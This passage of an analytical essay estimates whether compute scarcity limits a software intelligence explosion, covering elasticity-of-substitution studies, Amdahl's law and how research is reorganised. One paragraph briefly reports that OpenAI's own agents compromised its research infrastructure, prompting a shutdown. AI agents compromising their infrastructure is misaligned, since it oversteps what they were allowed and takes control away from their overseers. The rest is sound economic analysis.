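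Ho and Whitfill show that compute can stop an explosion even at ρ = 0, the case that Davidson describes as having no hard bottleneck. They measured research input at OpenAI from its staff and its compute spending after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Spending on compute grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85, both in natural logarithms, while software efficiency grew at about 1.1. Giving compute a weight of two thirds, its approximate share of research spending, the returns are

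r = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

In an explosion on fixed chips, only labour grows. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives labour a weight of one third, so the effective returns are a third of r, or about 0.3. The estimate of 1.4 for image recognition falls to about 0.5, and progress would accelerate only if r were above 3. Eth and Davidson halve their range, which matches a weight of one half on compute. A weight of two thirds would change their original range of 1 to 4 to 0.3 to 1.3.

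Ho and Whitfill consider their data weak because staff and spending at one company leave out the academic research it draws on. Including that research would probably raise r. Their adjustment also assumes that better algorithms do not make experiments cheaper. If experiments become cheaper as fast as AI labour does, both inputs grow together and the threefold reduction disappears. Whether research needs near-frontier experiments therefore matters even at ρ = 0.

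Training time could also limit how much research speeds up, if each new generation of AI needs months of training. Eth and Davidson answer that a company can use part of its software gains to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain in efficiency, it could train in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. They conclude that training would delay an explosion but not prevent it. However, the shorter run uses up about a third of the progress, counted in doublings, so an acceleration with r only slightly above 1 might not continue, as they acknowledge.

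### What Davidson concludes

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10 to 40 per cent. By an explosion he means at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. He calls his estimates very tentative and isn't sure he disagrees with Epoch AI's conclusion.

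The law of motion for algorithmic efficiency gives the research effort such an explosion would take. The table assumes that efficiency was tripling every year before the explosion, that all the gain comes from software, and that there is no crowding. It also keeps the equal weights on compute and labour and holds fixed the number of experiments the chips can run.

| Returns to research, r | Research effort needed all year, relative to today | Lowest ρ at which the ceiling is high enough |
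|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16,000 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 570 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 61 | −0.17 |

At ρ = −0.2, where the ceiling is 32, this kind of explosion cannot happen even if r is 4. Davidson's forecast therefore depends on either ρ being in the upper part of his range or experiments needing less compute as software improves. He expects experiments to need less compute, which makes his 10 to 40 per cent easier to defend than his estimate of ρ alone would.

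Bottlenecks would limit smaller accelerations less. Davidson argues that ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 give similar results until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The similarity is loose, since 1,000 times the labour gives a speedup of 10 with ρ = −0.2 and 32 with ρ = 0. But progress ten times as fast as today's would still be a dramatic change, and in this sense the bottleneck would bind late.

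### When AI also improves the chips

The compute argument assumes fixed hardware, but AI could also help design and build chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress on its own. It counts a loop as accelerating if its r is above 1, and adds the r values when loops operate together.

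| Feedback loop | Chance by itself | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software: AI improves algorithms, data and other software | about 50% | |
| Chip technology: AI designs better chips | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production: AI and robots build more chips | about 80% | about 90% |

For chip technology, the calculation starts from a historical r of about 5 for all research inputs. It attributes 60 per cent of this to thinking, then roughly doubles the result because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI. Allowing for easy ideas running out lowers r to about 4, still well above 1, although experts warn that current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits. For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in robot technology would bring r above 1. Scarce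 raw materials could lower r, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

The probabilities are rough, and they leave out regulation and other human limits. They also concern only whether progress speeds up, not how fast it becomes. The article's example of a self-accelerating process is the human population, which took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660 years to double again, and eventually only 40. Chip production could likewise have an 80 per cent chance of accelerating and still start slowly, because companies have to build factories first. The three loops may also fail together, since all of them weaken if more intelligence turns out to help research very little.

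The 50 per cent figure for software is also consistent with Davidson's 10 to 40 per cent, because it covers any sustained acceleration, whereas his covers only a 100,000-fold gain within a year.

### When no task is left to people

In Baumol's economy, growth falls towards zero because one sector never becomes more productive. If AI can do every task and keeps improving at all of them, there is no such sector. The slowest task still limits overall speed, but it gets faster too. Under Amdahl's law, the limit from tasks AI can't do disappears abruptly. If AI is 1,000 times faster than people at the tasks it does, the overall speedup depends on its share of the work as follows.

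| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 99.9% | 500 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Half of the final speedup comes from automating the last thousandth of the work. People who expect slow progress and people who expect an explosion can therefore agree on the arithmetic and disagree only about whether and when AI will do that last part.

This difference caused a misunderstanding in the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One sceptic imagined 200 activities in AI research, each taking up at least 0.1 per cent of the work, with AI vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and hardly any help with the other 10. Those 10 would still take at least 1 per cent of the work, so research could be at most 100 times faster. Defenders of the AI 2027 scenario replied that its "superhuman AI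 researcher" is by definition better than the best people at every research task, including those 10. The post's author agreed that the objection came mostly from misreading the scenario's milestones.

Full automation removes the limit that human tasks impose, but not the limit from compute. One commenter compared AI research with pure mathematics, which needs almost no computation. A billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster, would plausibly make mathematics advance more than 1,000 times faster. If the same copies worked on AI, they would have to share the available chips, and the supply of chips would still limit their progress.

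Kokotajlo and Lifland also reject the assumption that an unautomated task limits the speedup to the inverse of its share of researchers' time. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 2, but if AI chooses experiments that are five times as informative, the same running time yields five times the progress. This reply depends on better experiments being available to choose, and so on their guess about research taste.

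How long Amdahl's law applies depends on how soon the last tasks are automated. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the time between a superhuman coder, which does all the coding in AI research better than the best engineers, and a superhuman AI researcher. They give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher. Otherwise, they think human researchers working without AI and without more compute would need about four years to get from one to the other, with an 80 per cent interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

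They assume that AI speeds up this work 5-fold at the start and 25-fold at the end. The average over the period is about 12-fold, so four years of human work takes about four months. If the speedup rose only from 2-fold to 5-fold, the same work would take about 15 months. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave a median of just over six months, with a range extending to about two years.

The four years are a guess, and they assume that the missing skills would be fairly easy to teach. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30 per cent chance that the gap is a scientific problem instead of an engineering one, perhaps because a program can check whether code works, while nobody can quickly check whether a research idea is good. In their shadow projects, Kirgis and colleagues found the same division, with sound engineering but poor choices of experiment. The projects show that the gap existed in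 2026, but not how long it will last. The Baumol limit on AI research could be brief if AI learns research judgement as quickly as it learned to code, but if judgement takes decades of human work to automate, people would still set the pace for several years after a superhuman coder arrives.

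## Estimates of how far research labour can replace compute

Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of substitution, 0.7, would cap AI software progress at five to six times today's pace. Davidson's preferred range runs from a cap of about 30 times to no cap. Neither estimate comes from data on AI research. Epoch AI said, in a passage that Forethought quotes, that it knew of no good estimate for the field. Whitfill and Wu have since tried to measure the elasticity inside AI companies. They find that research labour replaces compute either easily or hardly at all, depending on one modelling choice.

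### Machines and workers in American factories

Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014) put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing at about 0.7, the figure that Erdil and Barnett borrowed. The final version (2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7, which puts the borrowed figure at the top.

They compared factories in places with different wages, using census data on more than 180,000 plants at a time. Local wage differences last for decades, so they show how factories adapt in the long run. Machines can go anywhere, so Oberfield and Raval assume that every factory pays the same price for them. They then estimate

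ln(r·K / w·L) = (σ − 1)·ln w + controls

where K is capital, L is labour, r is the price of capital and w is the local wage. With σ = 0.4, a factory that pays 10 per cent higher wages uses about 4 per cent more capital per worker. That is too little to offset the higher pay, so its spending on capital relative to labour is about 6 per cent lower. The estimates for individual factories lie roughly between 0.3 and 0.5. Productive areas might have both high wages and unusual machinery, so the two economists repeated the exercise using only wage differences with other causes, such as a pleasant climate that makes people accept lower pay. The results stayed between about 0.3 and 0.6.

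Manufacturing as a whole substitutes more easily than a single factory does. When wages rise, factories that rely on machines can undercut the others and gain customers. In the simplest version of the model, the total elasticity is

(1 − χ)·σ + χ·ε

where χ measures how much factories differ in their reliance on machines, and ε measures how readily customers switch between them. With σ = 0.4, χ = 0.1 and ε = 2, the total is 0.56. Oberfield and Raval attribute about a third of all substitution to such switching. An AI company could similarly move researchers from projects that need many chips to projects that need few, so an elasticity measured on one kind of project would understate what the whole company can do.

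Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in general vary much more. Oberfield and Raval list earlier results from 0.5 to 1.6. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and finds an average of 0.9. The average falls to 0.3 after correcting for publication bias, for comparisons between countries, and for studies that leave out companies' demand for capital. If compute and labour have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.3 caps the pace of research at about 1.3 times today's, and 0.9 caps it at about 500 times. Conclusions about AI research that rely on an elasticity from the rest of the economy therefore depend heavily on which estimate is used.

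Estimates of σ vary partly because of a problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez identified in 1978. Researchers cannot determine σ solely from records of output, inputs and their returns over time, because technology may be shifting towards machines while machines get cheaper. They need price variation that is unrelated to the direction of technology. Oberfield and Raval found it by comparing locations, but there are too few leading AI companies to compare in the same way.

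### Chips and staff at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek combined chips and people between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company picks the cheapest mix of research compute and staff that produces the research effort it wants. Such a company buys compute until the last dollar spent on chips yields as much research as the last dollar spent on people. With a CES function, this means

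K/L = [α/(1 − α) · w/r]^σ

where K is now research compute, L is staff, w is pay, r is the price of a unit of compute and α is the weight on compute. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + σ·ln(α/(1 − α))

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises 1.6-fold at σ = 0.7, twofold at σ = 1 and sixfold at σ = 2.58. Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant to control for lasting differences between companies. They count only human staff because they assume AI contributed little to research before 2025.

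AI companies publish few of these numbers, so the two economists assembled them from outside sources.

| Variable | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from the data company PitchBook | Includes people who do no research |
| Pay | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job advertisements, pay websites and news reports | Much guesswork outside those accounts |
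| Price of compute | Cloud rental rates for the chips each company probably used | Guesses about the mix of chips |
| Training compute | Sum over each company's models in Epoch AI's list of notable models | A year without a major release repeats the previous year's figure |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | The same fraction for every company and year |

With these data, the slope is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that reflects the near-frontier argument, in which research needs experiments close in size to the largest models. They replaced research compute with the number of such experiments a company can run,

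E = x·K/T

where T is training compute and x is the gain from learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. The line to estimate becomes

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln T + constant

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

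The table gives both estimates with their robustness checks. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true value should usually lie within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
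| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Each observation is one company in one year. The raw-compute results vary more across checks than Whitfill and Wu suggest in calling all the results similar. From 2020 onwards the raw-compute estimate is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1, and with the adjusted price it is below 1. Allowing for mistakes in the data raises the standard error of the main frontier estimate from 0.18 to 0.42. The range of plausible values then reaches about 0.7, the figure from manufacturing.

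### Why the same data give opposite answers

A made-up company shows how the two versions can disagree.

| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 200 |
| Pay per researcher | 1 | 1 |
| Units of research compute | 100 | 1,600 |
| Price per unit | 1 | 0.25 |
| Units needed for a frontier-sized experiment | 10 | 160 |
| Frontier-sized experiments the company can run | 10 | 10 |
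| Price of one such experiment | 10 | 40 |

Compute became four times cheaper relative to pay, and the company now uses eight times as much of it per researcher, which implies σ = ln 8 / ln 4 = 1.5. But a frontier-sized experiment became four times as expensive relative to pay, and the company runs half as many per researcher, which implies σ = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. In both calculations, compute's share of the budget rose from a half to two thirds. A rising share is a sign of substitutes if the input is getting cheaper and of complements if it is getting more expensive.

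Whitfill and Wu describe a way to choose between the versions. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not change the slope, but the slope falls from 2.58 to −0.10. They first posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they said they would choose the frontier version if they had to. In the later paper they do not favour either version, and they note that the raw-compute version has better data.

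The collapse is weak evidence, because research compute in their data is always a third of training compute. The left side of the frontier regression is therefore

ln(K/L) = ln T − ln 3 − ln L

and ln T is also on the right side. Once the regression controls for T, the only thing left to explain is headcount. The slope then shows whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when pay rose relative to the price of compute. The estimate of −0.10 means that they employed very slightly more. Any error in the figures for training compute is now on both sides too, so the slope could collapse even if raw compute were the right measure.

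In the frontier version of the model, the coefficient on ln T should equal 1 − σ, which gives another way to estimate σ. The published tables omit that coefficient, but growth rates from other studies can be used for a rough estimate. If the compute in leading models grows 4.1-fold a year and compute per dollar grows 1.3-fold, a frontier-sized experiment becomes about 3.2 times more expensive each year. If the number of experiments stays constant, as Whitfill and Wu assume, and staff doubles or triples each year, experiments per researcher fall by the same factor. With flat pay, these changes imply a σ between about 0.6 and 0.96. The inputs would still be complements, but far from perfect ones, and part of the range overlaps with Davidson's. The growth rates come from different sets of companies, so this is only a check on the order of magnitude.

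### The assumption of one third

Whitfill and Wu took the fraction from a report by the technology news outlet The Information that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI is unsure what the two categories mean. In its own breakdown, which separates the final runs of released models from everything else, research compute is about nine times training compute.

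A forum commenter similarly objected that Whitfill and Wu's method puts the cost of OpenAI's 2024 research compute at about $30 million, when the company had reportedly spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied that if true research compute is always q times their figure, ln q goes into the constant term and the slope stays the same.

This reply is correct, but it requires q to be uncorrelated with the relative price of compute. That price fell throughout the decade, so anything else that changed steadily is correlated with it. If companies spent a growing share of their chips on experiments, the raw-compute estimate of 2.58 is too low. In the frontier version, the fixed fraction means the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, apart from the constant x. Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

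Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez's problem also applies. Between 2014 and 2024, AI companies learned that larger models worked better. If that discovery led them to use more compute per employee, the regression would attribute the increase to cheaper chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to remove such influences by using local wages instead of each company's own pay. But most of the change in relative prices came from chips, and researchers can't tell from local wages why companies wanted more of them.

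Another commenter doubted that companies minimize costs. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18. A company minimizing costs would then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on chips, but he estimated Anthropic's pay bill at only 0.28 times its spending on research compute. The authors answered that the ratio is 0.7 in the best available figures, which come from OpenAI. That is closer to 2.5 but still well below it. They agreed that rapid hiring may have extra costs and that large buyers of chips may get discounts. If a company wants more researchers but cannot hire them fast enough, its mix of chips and staff is weak evidence of how well one replaces the other.

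### Counting better algorithms

One commenter on the forum pointed out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed both for experiments and for running AI researchers, so whether experiments and AI researchers are complements matters much less for an explosion. The authors agreed. Others were less sure that the two savings would grow at the same rate, since experiments mostly involve training models, while using AI researchers mostly means running them.

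Better algorithms may also affect the estimate of σ. If they make each chip more useful for research, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than rental prices have. A check in the paper's appendix adjusts the relative price of compute for this, assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, and obtains a σ of 0.89. That value would make compute and labour mild complements, even in the version of the estimate that had shown strong substitution.

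The adjustment described on the forum appears to be incomplete. Better algorithms lower the price of effective compute, but they also raise its quantity. If A is algorithmic efficiency, the company buys A·K units of effective compute at a price of r/A each, so the line should be

ln(A·K/L) = σ·ln(A·w/r) + constant

The formula has A on the right side but not on the left. To see how much this matters, suppose that each year compute per employee grows 4.1-fold, pay relative to the price of compute grows 1.73-fold, and A grows 2.83-fold (doubling every eight months). These rates approximately reproduce both published estimates.

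| Treatment of algorithmic efficiency | Calculation | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | ln 4.1 / ln 1.73 | 2.6 |
| Added to the price only | ln 4.1 / ln (1.73 × 2.83) | 0.89 |
| Added to the price and the quantity | ln (4.1 × 2.83) / ln (1.73 × 2.83) | 1.5 |

Adding the same growth to both sides moves an estimate above 1 closer to 1, but can't move it below 1 when the trends are steady. The full correction therefore weakens the evidence for strong substitution but doesn't turn it into evidence for complements. The correction doesn't change the frontier version, because better algorithms improve the efficiency of the experiments and the frontier model by the same proportion.

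### Weights in place of an elasticity

Ho and Whitfill assumed in their article for Epoch AI that σ equals 1, rather than estimating it. Under that assumption, compute's weight determines how much extra labour helps, and they calculated that weight from spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives compute a weight of 59 per cent. The weight rises to about 75 per cent after counting only research staff, adding pay in shares and using a broader definition of research, and they settled on two thirds.

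That weight cuts their returns to research to about 0.3. With the growth rates unchanged, a weight of 59 per cent gives 0.40 and a weight of 75 per cent gives 0.23. They also measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by counting published papers. The central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but all fall below 1 when divided by three to allow for fixed compute.

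The $1 billion in this calculation is the same unclear figure that Whitfill and Wu used. If research compute was closer to $4.5 billion, as Epoch AI's breakdown suggests, compute's weight would be about 87 per cent and the returns only 0.12. The commenter's guesses about Anthropic instead correspond to exponents of 0.58 for researchers and 0.24 for compute, which would give labour the larger weight. This large gap between a company's spending and an outsider's intuition could mean that companies misjudge the value of researchers, that they can't hire enough good ones, or that the intuition is wrong.

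Other modellers assume an answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly to simplify the mathematics. This assumption rules out a software explosion. Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiment compute strongly complements labour, but leaves a full account of compute's roles to later work.

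### Trials that could measure it

Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, called the earlier findings inconclusive in September 2026 and listed no other estimate. The method may also stop working as AI takes over research. Whitfill and Wu's regression works only if researchers' pay changes relative to the price of compute. AI systems doing research run on chips, so cheaper chips would make their labour cheaper too, and the relative price would change little. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

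They propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Random assignment would solve the problem that Diamond and his co-authors raised, because neither a team's budget nor its size would depend on the direction of technological change. Ho and Whitfill similarly proposed randomising researchers' compute budgets and measuring how much innovation each budget produces. They also want experiments that show how often algorithms that work in small runs work in large ones. Such tests are expensive, and testing at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which is more than most organisations have.

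A cheaper trial would use AI labour in place of people, and could increase labour far beyond what a company could hire. The table shows the predicted research effort for several values of σ, with equal weights and the same compute.

| σ | Twice the research labour | Ten times the research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (raw compute) | 1.47 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 (manufacturing) | 1.38 | 2.4 |
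| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 0 (frontier experiments, rounded) | 1 | 1 |

Doubling research labour could show whether labour and compute are perfect complements, but only a much larger increase would clearly distinguish an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from one of 1. In a trial with AI labour, extra labour could add little because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, not because compute is scarce.

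The cheapest method Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The third answer would show how much is lost to crowding, and the first two would then give the weight on compute and the elasticity. But answers about doubling would hardly distinguish the manufacturing figure from an elasticity of 1. Questions about ten times the researchers would distinguish them better, though fewer managers could answer from experience.

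Two recent benchmarks come close to such a trial. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. The AI researcher decides what to test and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. Each run has 40 hours on one H100 chip and at most 120 hours in total. Because every run has the same compute budget, the benchmark can measure the value of better judgement but not how far judgement replaces compute. Repeating it with 10 and 160 chip-hours would test that directly, though at a scale far below that of a leading AI company.

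*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) studied AI coding agents that chose how much of their compute budget to use. Across 312 runs, with the agent and model held fixed, the rank correlation between budget use and score was 0.55. Among runs that used more than three quarters of the budget, it fell to 0.12, which could be due to chance. The drop may reflect diminishing returns to compute, but according to the study, looking only at these runs would weaken the correlation anyway. An agent whose search is going well may also keep going, so higher compute use may be a result of success and not its cause.

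## Short-run and long-run substitution when research is reorganized

How easily companies can replace one input with another depends on how long they have to adjust. The short-run elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do so with their existing machines and methods, and the long-run elasticity measures this after they have replaced both. If the long-run elasticity is much higher, compute could limit AI research soon after AI labour becomes abundant, but limit it less once laboratories have changed how they work.

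A building company with one excavator and one operator gains almost nothing from hiring nine more operators. Within a year or two, it can sell the excavator and buy ten small ones for the same money. If operators stay plentiful for decades, manufacturers have a reason to invent equipment for large crews. Labor and equipment start as near-perfect complements and become closer to substitutes over time.

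### Choosing among techniques

Jones (2005), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, turned this into a model. The model gives a reason for the long-run Cobb-Douglas function he had assumed in a 2003 working paper. In the 2005 model, an idea is a production technique suited to a particular mix of capital and labour. Each technique allows little substitution between the two, but a company can switch techniques when its mix changes.

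Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute. Method A uses one unit of compute and one unit of labour for each research result. Method B relies on small, carefully designed runs, so it uses a quarter of the compute and four times the labour. The table also includes method C, which uses a sixteenth of the compute and sixteen times the labour of method A, and a case where a method exists for every mix of compute and labour that follows this pattern.

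| Units of labour | Results with A alone | With A and B | With A, B and C | With a method for every mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 160 | 160 | 200 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 25,600 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

With method A alone, extra labour adds no output and σ is 0. Adding a second method raises the ceiling from 100 to 400 but doesn't remove it. The last column shows the Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, where σ is 1 and there is no ceiling, even though each method in it is as rigid as method A.

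Jones explains why the available techniques might fall along such a line. Let technique i produce min(bᵢ·K, aᵢ·L), where bᵢ is its output per unit of capital and aᵢ its output per worker. Suppose the values of a and b across techniques follow independent Pareto distributions, in which each doubling of quality cuts the number of techniques by a constant proportion. Out of N known techniques, the number that reach at least a and b is then about

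N · a^(−v) · b^(−u)

where u and v describe how rare good techniques are. The best available combinations are those for which this number is about 1. To produce Y, a company needs a = Y/L and b = Y/K. Substituting these gives

Y = N^(1/(u+v)) · K^(u/(u+v)) · L^(v/(u+v))

which is a Cobb-Douglas function.

Jones's Cobb-Douglas result depends on a and b, a technique's productivity with each input, being independent. *A new class of production functions*, a reply to Jones, shows that the long-run function is no longer Cobb-Douglas when his assumptions are relaxed slightly. If techniques that use workers well also tend to use machines well, one technique is best for almost every mix of the two, so switching techniques helps little and the long-run elasticity of substitution stays below 1. The elasticity can exceed 1 if techniques that are good with one input tend to be bad with the other.

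Nobody knows which case describes AI research. The model also assumes that new ideas arrive for every mix of thinking and compute, regardless of the mix in use. AI companies have always had expensive researchers and a fast-growing stock of chips, so they have had little reason to look for methods that use enormous amounts of thinking to save compute. Many such methods may exist, or only a few.

### Long-run estimates that stay below 1

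In his note for Forethought, Davidson writes that the Cobb-Douglas function describes long-run growth well and that longer-run estimates of ρ tend to be higher, though he doesn't say how much higher. Some of the best long-run evidence still puts σ below 1. Oberfield and Raval's comparison of places with lasting wage differences reflects decades of adjustment, but its estimate for American manufacturing is 0.5 to 0.7. Gechert and colleagues' corrected average is 0.3.

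These estimates may miss part of Jones's mechanism. Companies in low-wage towns can buy machines invented for high-wage cities, so comparing places shows how companies choose among existing techniques but not how a change in the overall mix of inputs leads to new ones. The very long-run elasticity could therefore be higher than comparisons between factories suggest.

The usual evidence for a long-run elasticity of 1 is that labour's and capital's shares of income changed little for much of the twentieth century, while capital per worker grew enormously. But the model in Aghion et al. also produces a stable capital share with σ below 1, if companies keep automating tasks at a steady pace. The modelled economy looks Cobb-Douglas only while the automation continues. A laboratory could likewise avoid being limited by compute while it kept finding new methods, and become limited again when it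 stopped.

### Forty years to rebuild the factory

Electric motors, whose history the economic historian Paul David described in 1990, are a standard example of how long reorganization can take. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Long shafts wasted power, so owners built factories several storeys high and placed the machines that needed the most power nearest the engine. The whole system had to turn even when only one machine was working.

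The first central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then be single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and managers could stop one section without stopping the rest. Productivity in American manufacturing grew much faster in the 1920s than in the previous two decades.

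Reorganization was slow because owners had little reason to demolish factories that still worked, electricity was expensive at first, and engineers and architects had to learn the new layout by building it. The case shows how long reorganization can take, but not how large the elasticity of substitution eventually becomes, because better motors and cheaper power arrived at the same time as the new layouts.

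### Could AI researchers reorganize in weeks?

Davidson applies Jones's explanation to the arrival of millions of AI researchers. He expects research to speed up little at first, because laboratories have organised their work around scarce researchers. The AI researchers would then find a better way to organise it, and there would be no hard ceiling on the speedup. Such changes have taken people years or decades, but he thinks fast-thinking AI could make them in days or weeks, so an observer might see only a ρ close to 0.

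He ranks this among the less important of his seven reasons for expecting compute to matter less than economists' estimates imply, and he concludes from it only that values of ρ very close to 0 deserve as much weight as the published ones. But it also supports the reason he ranks highest, that a company needs only one good route to better AI.

An AI company would avoid some of the factories' delays, because it can change its software without demolishing a building and AI agents can rewrite code quickly. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), coding agents have cut the time it takes to test experimental tools at OpenAI from several days to one.

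Learning whether a new research method works is harder to speed up, because finding better methods is itself research and may need experiments. A laboratory that wants to judge ideas from runs a hundredth of the usual size has to test a sample of ideas at both sizes to find out whether small runs predict large ones. If each large run takes 1 per cent of its chips for a month, testing 100 ideas occupies all the chips for a month, however fast the researchers think. Three such rounds on half the chips take six months.

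This illustration gives a delay of months, much longer than Davidson's days or weeks and much shorter than the factories' four decades. It could be too pessimistic, since a company could include its records of past runs at many sizes in the sample, and about a quarter of the innovations Barnett examined needed almost no compute to check. But if compute and thinking are strong complements in the short run, a shortage of compute also slows the search for ways around that shortage.

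A company can quickly reassign the chips it already owns. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August 2026, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reports that in the following week, within the company's reinforcement learning workloads, chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent while chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that about an eighth of the chips in those workloads were reassigned within a week. Because the chips moved from one set of experiments to another, the episode is evidence about flexibility, not about whether thinking can replace experiments.

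Changing how people and systems work took longer. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Part of the fall came from a deliberate two-week pause in some of the training, so the figures don't show how long the rebuilding alone would have taken.

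New hardware takes even longer, because designing and manufacturing a chip usually takes years and faster thinking shortens only part of that. OpenAI has designed a chip called Jalapeño for running models, which would suit a company that runs many AI researchers, and planned to begin using it at the end of 2026. An intelligence explosion that ended within a year would mostly have to use hardware designed before it began.

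### Smaller runs and earlier stops

If the long-run production function for AI research is Cobb-Douglas with equal weights on labour and compute, 1,000 times the labour produces about 32 times as many results on the same chips. Each result would then have to use about 1/32 of the compute it uses now.

Researchers can save compute by stopping unpromising experiments early. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, and a full test of each uses one unit of compute. If researchers check every run after a tenth of its length and stop the 80 least promising, the total falls from 100 units to 28. They could also begin with runs a tenth of the size, stop 80 of those early in the same way, then give the remaining 20 ideas full-size tests and stop 16 of those after a tenth of the run. The total is then 8.4 units, so the same chips can test about 12 times as many ideas.

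This gain depends on stopping the right runs. If each round of stopping wrongly discards 30 per cent of the good ideas, only about half survive both rounds, and the gain falls from 12 to just under 6. Ideas that help only at large scale are the most likely to be discarded, as sparse attention would have been in the small models that Sanderson and colleagues trained. Real laboratories would also gain less than this because they already try ideas on small models first.

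Early stopping replaces compute with attention, and AI agents can supply a lot of attention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that agents succeeded without help at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them. Agents are therefore already fairly good at watching runs, though deciding whether a run's idea deserves more compute is harder.

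AI labour can also reduce the compute that a given program needs. OpenAI credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to cut the cost of serving its products by 20 per cent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* (2026). At that lower cost, the same budget serves a quarter more requests. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) also credits the company's research and technical teams with the optimizations behind the model family's efficiency. Such savings would make AI researchers cheaper to run, but they are weak evidence about whether AI can reduce the compute that experiments need.

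### The 100-fold shift towards AI researchers

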